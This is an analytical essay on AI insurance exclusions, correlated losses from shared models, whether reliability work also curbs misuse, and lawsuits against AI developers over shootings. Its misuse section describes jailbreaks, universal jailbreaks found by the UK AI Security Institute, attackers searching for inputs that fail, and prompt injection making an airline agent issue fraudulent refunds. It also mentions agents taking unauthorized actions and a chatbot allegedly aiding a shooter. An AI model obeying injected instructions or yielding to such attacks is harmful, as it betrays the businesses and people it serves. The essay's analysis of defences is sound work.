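Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses". The exclusion applies to any injury "arising out of" such a system, a phrase that can be read broadly. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, a researcher explains to Rosanes that if a builder used AI only for one estimate, and that estimate contributed to a later accident, the exclusion could still apply.

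These forms matter little when an AI fabricates a citation for a lawyer or invents a fare rule for an airline, because general liability insurance usually doesn't cover the resulting financial loss anyway. The exclusions would matter more to a company whose chatbot libels a competitor, or whose product injures somebody because of an AI-generated instruction.

A law firm has more to fear from an exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote for errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and for policies that protect company directors. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management, it also removes cover for claims over a failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. A firm with this exclusion in its policy could lose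 its cover if it copied an AI-generated fake case from another firm's draft.

Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter. This breadth may work against the insurer, because courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favor. Courts have not yet decided a leading case on how far AI exclusions reach.

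Some insurers of architects and engineers exclude AI-generated drawings, specifications and code from coverage. Leung, Zhang and colleagues found that these insurers justify the exclusion by citing research on how often AI tools give false answers to legal questions. Insurers that use error rates from another profession probably have little data on the one they insure.

Verisk is also considering an optional exclusion for AI agents. An agent built on a language model arguably fits the existing definition, because it works by generating text and code. A separate form would remove that doubt and might let an insurer exclude agents while still covering chatbots.

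### Filing an exclusion is different from using it

American insurers usually have to file new policy forms with state regulators. By April 2026, regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants.

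Rosanes reports a more detailed count published by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. By 31 July 2026, the marketplace had found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were "in force". Each record is a filing in one state, so an insurer that wants the same exclusion in 40 states needs 40 of them, and more if it sells several kinds of insurance. Once a filing is in force, the insurer can add the exclusion to its policies in that state, but it doesn't have to. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, so each probably accounts for dozens of records.

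Filing an exclusion is weak evidence that an insurer plans to use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, and a spokesman later said the company automatically adopts ISO's standard forms. Insurers also file forms of all kinds in bulk. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes an analysis of over 40,000 forms filed in less than four months. The analysis's presenters thought the insurers filing the most were preparing early for the renewal season.

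There is little evidence of how widely insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO exclusions, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurance Business' *US businesses move toward proactive risk but coverage gaps persist* reports that some insurers have begun to adopt them, but doesn't say how many. Business policies typically last a year, so most customers would first see an exclusion at renewal. A lawyer quoted by Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of how widely insurers would use them. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. None of these sources gives the number of policies that contain an exclusion. Large brokers such as Aon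 and Marsh handle enough renewals to produce a good estimate.

Marsh, the largest broker, opposes the exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. He warned that Marsh would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed AI exclusions. Studer argues that AI is often just one of several causes of a familiar kind of loss, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the others (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For example, if a van driver following an AI-planned route hits a cyclist, the insurer and its client could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of AI.

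Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so it has a commercial reason to want broad cover. It also directs enough business to make an insurer hesitate before excluding a risk. Lam, by contrast, argues that an underwriter who can't exclude a risk might refuse to insure the client at all.

The two sides also interpret the record differently. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, points to "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers can point to American lawsuits over generative AI, which rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and more than doubled in 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance. But the lawsuit figures are a poor measure of how much AI mistakes cost insurers, because a lawsuit does not always lead to an insurance claim and a third of these suits concerned patents, copyright, or privacy and similar personal rights.

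### What AI insurance pays for

A small number of specialists sell affirmative coverage, which names AI losses expressly.

| Insurer | On sale from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | AI that performs worse than its seller guaranteed to customers |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Liability for model errors and failures by AI agents |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | Hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and data leaks by AI agents |
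| Testudo | January 2026 | Liability of mid-sized businesses, including for hallucinations |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability of small businesses |
| Cowbell | January 2027 | "AI incidents" at small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents |

Munich Re's aiSure insures guarantees about an AI system's accuracy. Suppose a software company guarantees law firms that its research tool will put a fabricated citation in no more than one brief in 1,000. If the tool does worse, the company owes its customers compensation, and Munich Re covers that cost. The premium rises with the volume of use, and each guarantee has its own limit. AI developers' standard terms contain no such guarantee, but aiSure shows that an insurer will cover losses from an AI system's errors if it can examine the system and charge for the risk.

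Armilla and AIUC sell liability policies, which cover claims made against the client. AIUC, whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, ties its cover to an audit of the client's AI agents.

Cowbell is unusually specific about which AI failures it covers. According to National Law Review, it will pay if an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy can cover the client's own costs as well as claims by other people. Those costs include misdirected payments, excessive bills for AI usage and the work of correcting bad output. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for whatever its agents buy, so a business whose agent paid the wrong supplier might be able to recover the loss from Cowbell when it couldn't from OpenAI.

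The uses these insurers refuse are harder to learn, because insurers generally don't publish their contracts. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat, relying on public material such as product pages and regulatory filings. They found a stated position on the threat in 461 of the possible combinations, and 53% of these were offers of cover. By their count, AIUC covers 44 of the threats, Armilla 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re 12. If a product page claimed to cover hallucinations, they counted hallucinations as covered, so they treat their totals as an upper limit. They found no product that claimed to cover employees' unauthorized use of AI tools, and they found several exclusions that would remove cover for it.

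Buyers also can't check how readily these insurers pay. None has published its claims record, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote. The cover on offer doesn't match the incidents that people report. A companion study compared insurance products with 3,054 incidents. Seven products covered "model drift", a gradual decline in a model's performance, but no recorded incident involved it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Insurers may prefer to cover drift because they can measure it. Drift also seldom makes the news, so a collection of public incidents would tend to miss it.

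Munich Re and AIUC offer cover of up to $50 million, and Armilla up to $25 million. Even $25 million is plenty for the hypothetical law firm, as it would cover 1,250 fabricated citations at $20,000 each, but these limits are very low for a large AI developer. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A $300 million policy would have paid a fifth of that settlement, and a $50 million policy about 3%.

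### Why insurers fear a shared model more than a large claim

Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, AI Central reports. He is more worried about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Insurers call this a correlated loss.

Insurance depends on separate accidents averaging out. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in any year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $10 million. If the losses are independent, there will nearly always be between 80 and 120 claims, so the insurer is fairly safe with $12 million. Now suppose all 10,000 clients use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing and costing every client $100,000. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in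 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other.

A much weaker connection can also cause trouble. If *n* clients each have a probability *p* of making a claim, and ρ is the correlation between any two clients' claims, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). This measures how far a typical year strays from the average. In this example, it is about 10 claims with no correlation, but about 100, as large as the average, with a correlation of only 0.01. Quadrupling the number of clients would cut the standard deviation from 10% of the average to 5% if claims were independent, but would leave it near 100% with the 0.01 correlation.

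Three companies supply most of the models that businesses use, so many of an insurer's clients are likely to depend on the same model. An insurer can limit how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast, but it may not know which clients share a model, particularly if it is built into another vendor's software. Silent coverage makes the exposure harder to count, because one failure could produce claims under cyber, product and professional policies at the same time. Insurers share the cost of hurricanes through contracts that use a storm's date, place and measured strength. Leung and colleagues point out that a model failure has no obvious scale of severity, and they found no product that covers losses from one across an insurer's whole client base.

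It's unclear how strongly AI losses are correlated. Customers of one model share its faults, but they don't necessarily suffer losses at the same time. ChatGPT has been inventing citations for lawyers since at least 2023, but the resulting cases have reached judges one by one, depending on who failed to check. If an update doubled a model's error rate, every client's expected loss would rise, but an insurer that noticed could charge more at the next renewal. A sudden failure would be much worse, such as an update that made thousands of companies' agents delete records overnight. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and cyber insurers came through without a crisis. But agents that delete records or send money could do more lasting damage than a crashed computer.

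Fear of correlated loss also doesn't explain why the exclusions are so broad. CG 40 47 excludes even isolated mistakes. An insurer could keep covering those and cap its total payments for any one model provider's failure, which Leung and colleagues expect some insurers to try.

### Do exclusions make businesses more careful?

An exclusion moves the loss back to the business, which should then have more reason to prevent it. If the hypothetical law firm lost its silent cover and did no checking, the better model would again save it $180,000 a year. On this view, exclusions increase demand for more accurate models, although some firms will hire a clerk to check citations instead.

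But the firm has to know about the exclusion, and Lucas reports that most policyholders haven't checked their cover. A firm that wrongly believes it is insured will go on as before until its first large loss.

A business also has less reason to prevent harm that it couldn't pay for. Suppose a small contractor with $500,000 in assets relies on AI for a calculation, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that causes $5 million in injuries. The expected harm is $5,000, but the contractor can lose only its $500,000, so its expected loss is $500. It would not pay $1,000 for a check that removed the whole risk. An insurer covering the full $5 million would gain from the check and could require it or lower the premium in return. Without insurance, the contractor is less careful, and the people it injures may collect only a tenth of what it owes them.

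CSIS emphasizes this second effect. It accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal" because they refuse AI risks when they could set conditions for covering them, as they did with fire. But an exclusion can only end pressure that insurers were already applying, and few can have applied much under policies that never mentioned AI. Some have now started, including Beazley, which asks clients how they govern their AI before agreeing to cover them. For most other businesses, the exclusions remove a demand for care that insurers might have made later.

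What businesses lose from an AI exclusion depends on whether they can buy the cover from another insurer. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, so a business that meets an exclusion elsewhere may be able to get cover there. Contractors have fewer choices. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Trades Coverage found no equivalent product that would restore contractors' AI cover, at least among "admitted" insurers, those licensed by the state.

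Some businesses may use less AI. They would have fewer AI errors, but developers would gain only if a more accurate model could win those customers back.

The case for exclusions is strongest for firms that read their policies and can pay for their own mistakes. It also applies to the largest developers, which must pay most of a large loss themselves because nobody will sell them enough cover. It is weakest for small businesses whose errors can injure people. A comparison with Minnesota, the only state where Trades Coverage found no exclusion filings, could test whether exclusions make contractors more careful. If they do, contractors in neighboring states should start checking AI-generated estimates more often than Minnesota contractors after the neighboring states' policies come up for renewal. A survey could measure this, although insurers outside the admitted market may already be using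 exclusions in Minnesota.

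## Do measures against error also prevent misuse?

A law firm buys a more accurate model to avoid accidents, but someone who misuses a model wants the harmful output and will keep trying to get it.

### Ordinary failure and deliberate attack

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000. If the failure rate is *e* and someone makes *n* independent requests, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. A person who asks 200 questions a year has about a 0.2% chance of getting a harmful answer that year. Someone who tries 100,000 times to get one has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

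Now suppose the developer cuts the failure rate to one in a million. The ordinary user's risk falls to 0.02% a year. The attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%, but a million attempts would bring it back to 63%. If software can make each attempt for a tenth of a cent, the attacker's bill rises from $100 to $1,000, which wouldn't stop a serious attacker.

Real attempts at misuse are rarely independent. A model that refuses a request once may refuse it every time, which helps the defender. An attacker also has to tell a working answer from a wrong one, which a novice may be unable to do. But attackers can learn from their failures, and they can send requests that ordinary users don't.

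That freedom to choose changes the failure rate. Let *w*(*x*) be the share of ordinary requests that take the form *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the model fails on *x*. The failure rate in ordinary use is the sum of *w*(*x*)*f*(*x*) over all requests. An attacker ignores *w* and looks for the request with the highest *f*. Suppose one in a billion ordinary requests takes a form that the model always answers harmfully. That flaw adds only one in a billion to the ordinary failure rate, but an attacker who finds it succeeds every time. The law firm would never notice the flaw, so it would pay nothing to have it fixed.

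Deliberate attacks succeed far more often than one time in 100,000. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes how this government body, which studies the risks of advanced AI, tested 22 models. In 1.8 million attempts to break the models' safeguards, the institute identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviors, or about one for every 29 attempts, and every model was vulnerable. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of success. The rate is only a rough guide to any one attacker's chances, because it averages over models and tasks of very different difficulty.

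### What customers gain from each kind of safety work

How far the demand for reliability helps against misuse depends on which safety work customers are paying for.

| Main purpose | Examples | Who pays | Effect on ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing errors | Source checking, calibrated uncertainty | Businesses that use AI | Fewer costly mistakes |
| Reducing both errors and misuse | Resistance to manipulated inputs, access limits, monitoring | Businesses and developers | Fewer thefts and unauthorized actions, but more restrictions |
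| Preventing catastrophic misuse | Safeguards against help with biological weapons | Developers and governments | Little direct gain, and some refused requests |

The law firm wants source checking and calibrated uncertainty (confidence that matches how often the model is right), but these do little to stop a person who intends harm, and they might help that person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study by the institute in which people with no scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. The institute counts a plan as infeasible if it leaves out an essential component, so a model's mistakes are an accidental obstacle to misuse, and a more accurate model removes part of that obstacle. Calibrated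 uncertainty would also help a novice judge which answers to trust. The study measured written plans and not success in a laboratory, but it suggests that accuracy could increase the danger from misuse unless safeguards improve too.

The case for a shared benefit is much stronger when the customer is the victim. Outsiders can hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an AI agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. If an airline's agent obeys such instructions and issues fraudulent refunds, the airline loses money, so it has good reason to pay for an agent that ignores them. It will also want to limit what the agent can do and record what it does, because both precautions reduce the damage from the agent's own mistakes as well.

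Businesses already buy products of this kind. FIOR, a British company founded in 2025, sells a gateway that checks an agent's identity and permissions before letting it act. FIOR's founder says many companies have told him they can't benefit from AI until they trust the controls on their agents. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that an outside firm examined 72 security claims about the product and found none unmet. The firm assessed the gateway's security, not how much misuse it prevents.

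FIOR's product closely matches official advice. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim guidance on agents. It recommended giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, blocking network access by default, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and being able to stop an agent immediately. These precautions require money and staff time, and an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes fail to finish legitimate work, but the business that accepts these drawbacks also gets the protection.

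A criminal who runs their own agent will not buy a gateway to restrain it. To stop that person, the model's developer has to monitor every account, including those of paying customers who want harmful outputs. Monitoring can be useful even if it misses almost every attack. If the developer of the earlier model, which fails once in 100,000 requests, notices one attack in 1,000 and then closes the account, the attacker gets about 1,000 attempts per account and has about a 1% chance of succeeding before losing it. The attacker would need roughly 100 accounts to get back to a 63% chance of success. Identity checks that make new accounts hard to open would help further.

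Customers have mixed feelings about that kind of monitoring. The same logs can help a business find out why its agent made a mistake, but a law firm may not want a developer reading its clients' files, and some customers will pay extra for less monitoring.

Safeguards against help with biological weapons benefit the ordinary customer even less. A terrorist attack could kill the customer, but refusing to pay for the safeguard would hardly change that risk, since it protects people whether or not they pay. The safeguard also slightly inconveniences the customer whenever it blocks a harmless request. Suppose a developer receives 10 million harmless questions about biology a day and 10 dangerous ones. A filter that blocks 99% of the dangerous questions and 0.1% of the harmless ones would turn away 10,000 legitimate questions a day to stop about 10 dangerous ones. Society might accept that trade,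 but a biologist whose question is blocked may switch to a competitor that has no filter.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that filter conversations for dangerous content, mainly about weapons. In the company's 2025 paper of the same name, they cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, an increase that could be due to chance, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. So refusals need not be a serious burden, but somebody has to pay for the extra computing, and a law firm would get no benefit from paying its share.

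Developers install these safeguards anyway, and the system cards (safety documents) they publish with new models help explain why. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protection against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies were following their own policies on catastrophic risk. Those policies may protect their reputations and help them avoid regulation, but they didn't come from businesses asking for fewer mistakes.

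### The misuse requirements in AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the insurance start-up AIUC, shows in more detail what protection business buyers look for. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 requirements in the January 2026 version. Six of them call for tests by qualified outsiders, but neither of the two requirements on misuse does.

| Risk | What the list requires |
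|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | Outside testing |
| Harmful outputs, such as dangerous advice or offensive content | Outside testing every three months |
| Answers outside the agent's job | Outside testing every three months |
| Other risks that the company defines | Outside testing every three months |
| Hallucinations | Outside testing every three months |
| Unauthorized actions by the agent | Outside testing every three months |
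| Help with cyberattacks | Guardrails, with documentation |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Guardrails, with documentation |

According to LatticeFlow, the AIUC-1 standard requires a company to have guardrails against misuse "implemented and documented". *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, says "implement or document", which might let a company pass with paperwork alone. Both are summaries, and AIUC revises the standard every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), the security vendor Mindgard's guide to the standard as of mid-2026, says adversarial testing is mandatory for security, safety and reliability, but doesn't say so for the category on harm to society, which contains the two misuse requirements.

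The mandatory tests probably also catch some misuse. The auditing firm Schellman (2026) says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. Another auditor, Sensiba (2026), confirms that AIUC tests an agent with thousands of adversarial prompts before certifying it. An agent that resists manipulation is harder to use for crime. A company could also include weapons in its own list of risks, which outside testers would then have to cover. But because the scenarios are based on past incidents, many will test for attempts to extract customer data and few, if any, for attempts to start an epidemic.

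The standard also reflects who seeks certification. Sensiba's first audit was of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Cresta's clients would care a lot about invented refund policies and leaked account details, and much less about whether a caller could get help with a virus. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the company seeking a certificate decides which agent, tools and data it covers. A company could therefore have a well-protected product certified while selling a riskier one that isn't.

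It is reasonable to expect the developer of the underlying model, not a customer-service company, to guard against biological weapons. But then AIUC-1 would need to make the companies that follow it ask about the developer's safeguards. LatticeFlow's list requires companies to vet their model suppliers on data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance, but not on safeguards against misuse. A developer with weak protection against weapons requests could therefore lose no sales to companies that follow the standard. AIUC doesn't claim that ordinary business insurance can solve this problem. Trout, who works at AIUC, and colleagues expect biological and similar threats to need their own institutions.

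### How much effort safeguards withstand

The UK institute's December 2025 report has the best public evidence on the strength of misuse safeguards. The institute's testers, posing as attackers, found a "universal jailbreak" in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. The answers the testers got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

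Some systems were much harder to break than others. The AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack. The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

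That result shows that determined work on safeguards can succeed, but it compares only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. Seven hours is also not long. At $200 an hour, a criminal group could hire someone with the same skills for about $1,400, then reuse the jailbreak until the developer noticed and fixed it. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts. It also cautions, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that a model's willingness to answer may be a poor measure of danger, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

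The institute also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success of attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). This evidence is indirect, because GPQA scores aren't error rates in everyday business use, but it suggests that better answers don't automatically bring better safeguards. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

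Customers don't seem to have directed much of that money. Protection is often strongest against biological misuse, where customers gain least. The institute usually found jailbreaks much more easily for other harmful requests, and models answered some of those without any jailbreak. If business demand were the main influence, protection would probably be strongest against fraud and hacking, which cost companies money every year. The institute suggests instead that some kinds of misuse are easier to block without turning away good customers, because fewer people have legitimate reasons to make similar requests. Security professionals ask about hacking all the time, while few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

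Even a business that wanted to reward good safeguards would struggle to identify them. The institute doesn't name the models in its comparisons, so a buyer can learn that one leading system took 40 times as long to break as another, but not which system it was. The institute might lose access to models if it published the names. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They credit the taxpayer-funded institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released.

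The difference between accuracy and safeguards is clearest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users keep all the accuracy that the developer paid for, but they can cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests and switch off any outside filter. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that users have already downloaded. In late 2025, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading closed models can therefore only delay dangerous uses, though the delay gives governments and other defenders time to prepare.

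### Could paid work carry over?

An optimist can still expect misuse prevention to benefit in the long run. Companies that pay to protect their agents create jobs for people who know how to attack AI systems. Those people build test collections, filters and monitoring software, and they get used to retesting products after every change. When a developer later needs safeguards against weapons requests, it can hire these people and adapt their tools.

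Some training methods could plausibly reduce both error and misuse. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which the institute credits with strengthening safeguards, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A model that is good at following written rules might follow both an airline's refund policy and a ban on weapons advice. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents break far fewer customer-service rules, which fits this idea, but they didn't test whether the same agents had become harder to misuse.

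In the known cases, people and tools have mostly come from work done for safety's sake rather than from commercial work. According to Mindgard, AIUC's founders came from Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey, and two nonprofits that study AI risk, the Center for AI Safety and METR. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the UK institute's publicly funded testing tools. Commercial work may later help safety work, since people who move into a profitable industry can also move back.

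There is also reason to doubt that safeguards built against error will prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute found that a model could be well protected against biological misuse but poorly protected against other kinds, partly because developers design some filters for a single subject. If protection against one form of misuse doesn't extend to another in the same model, a citation checker is unlikely to help against either. The staff's skills may still transfer, since a team that has built one filter should be able to build the next more quickly.

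Researchers could test for a direct benefit by switching off the weapons filters on successive versions of a model and attacking each one. Ideally the versions would differ only in the reliability training that businesses had paid for. If later versions took longer to break, the training itself would have made misuse harder. To test for an indirect benefit, developers could record where their misuse teams got their people and software, and whether teams that inherited commercial tools produced working safeguards sooner than teams that didn't.

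Incident reports could provide evidence from real use. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC proposes that reports of AI incidents distinguish technical failures from misuse and name the control that prevented or limited the loss. With enough of these reports, researchers could count how often a control that a business bought to prevent mistakes also stopped a criminal. The counts would mostly cover fraud and hacking, because attempts at catastrophic misuse are too rare to produce many reports.

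## Who pays for crimes committed with AI or by AI agents?

A person who commits an attack with a chatbot's help owes the victims damages, but is often dead, in prison or unable to pay, so victims sue the developer, which has money. They usually have no contract with the developer, so its disclaimers and damage caps don't bind them. Courts then have to decide when a company should pay for another person's crime.

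### When the law blames a company for someone else's crime

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. American courts generally hold that nobody has a duty to protect a stranger from a third person, but a company can owe one if its own conduct created the risk, or if it has a "special relationship" with the attacker or the victim. The best-known special-relationship case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

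The victim also has to prove causation, and a crime can break the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the injury because the criminal made a free choice. If a shop sells a hammer and the buyer kills somebody with it, the buyer is responsible, not the shop. Colin Doyle, a law professor at LMU, told CBC News that the legal system generally "disfavors having a company be responsible" for other people's independent actions. But a crime doesn't break the chain if the risk of such a crime was the reason to take care. A landlord who leaves a front-door lock broken after several burglaries can't avoid liability by blaming the next burglar.

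A company that loses in court may not owe the full damages. Suppose a jury values a death at $10 million, of which $4 million is for lost earnings and the rest is for the family's loss of companionship, and assigns 90% of the blame to the gunman and 10% to a careless developer. If the gunman can't pay, California makes the developer pay all of the lost earnings but only 10% of the rest, for a total of $4.6 million. In Florida, the developer might owe the full $10 million, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that a store couldn't reduce the damages it owed by assigning some of the blame to the gunman who had shot a customer in its parking lot.

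### Gun makers have a statute to protect them

Similar claims against gun makers have mostly failed for decades. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in marketing and distribution. Dozens of cities began suing the industry in the late 1990s, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. Victims can still sue over a defective design, but not if somebody fired the gun in a deliberate crime, because the statute treats that crime as the only legal cause of the injury.

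The act also has an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it against Remington, which made the rifle used in the shooting, by arguing that its advertising broke Connecticut's consumer protection law. In 2022, Remington's insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. But the exception is narrow. In 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they helped dealers sell to traffickers, and indifference to illegal sales was not enough.

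No comparable statute protects AI developers, and Section 230 fits chatbots poorly. Developers also have more control than a gun maker, which can't see what happens to a rifle after the sale. OpenAI can read a ChatGPT conversation, refuse to continue it and close the account. This makes it harder for the company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen or prevented a crime. A developer that releases an open-weight model is closer to a gun maker, because it can't watch or stop people who run their own copies.

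If chatbot suits started to succeed, developers could ask Congress for the protection from lawsuits that it gave gun makers. Gun makers' experience suggests that a wave of lawsuits can lead Congress to remove the liability that plaintiffs were trying to enforce.

### Suits over violence against other people

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, pleaded not guilty. In May 2026, the family of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, sued OpenAI. They allege that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that it told him how to operate his weapons and when the campus would be busiest (Gold, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*, 2026). They also complain that ChatGPT never flagged these conversations (CNA, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT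 gave factual information available in public sources and did not encourage a crime.

In one of the Florida State suits, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). It has also relied on the First Amendment, which one victim's widow says cannot shield its conduct (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, 2026). The First Amendment doesn't always protect instructions for crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its advice. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI is not expected to concede anything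 similar. The victims have since amended several of the suits, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

The largest group of cases concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school, and then committed suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 because of violent content, without telling the police, and the shooter later opened a second. Relatives, survivors, the school district and the province have filed 41 suits in a California federal court. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports their allegation that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British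 Columbia says the company's leaders rejected that advice, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI says the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk, which is its threshold for a police referral.

These plaintiffs rely partly on *Tarasoff*. OpenAI replied in November that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so a therapist's duty does not apply (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). It also pointed out that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 use had dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three. Those facts matter to foreseeability. A therapist usually knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees only text from a stranger. But OpenAI employs people to look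 for this danger, and two of them allegedly identified it in this case.

OpenAI wants a court in British Columbia to hear the cases. The province says they should stay in California because the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). The location could greatly change how much OpenAI would have to pay if it lost. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly C$500,000, and relatives cannot recover damages for grief under British Columbia's wrongful death statute. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, scheduled a hearing for 17 December on where the cases should be heard.

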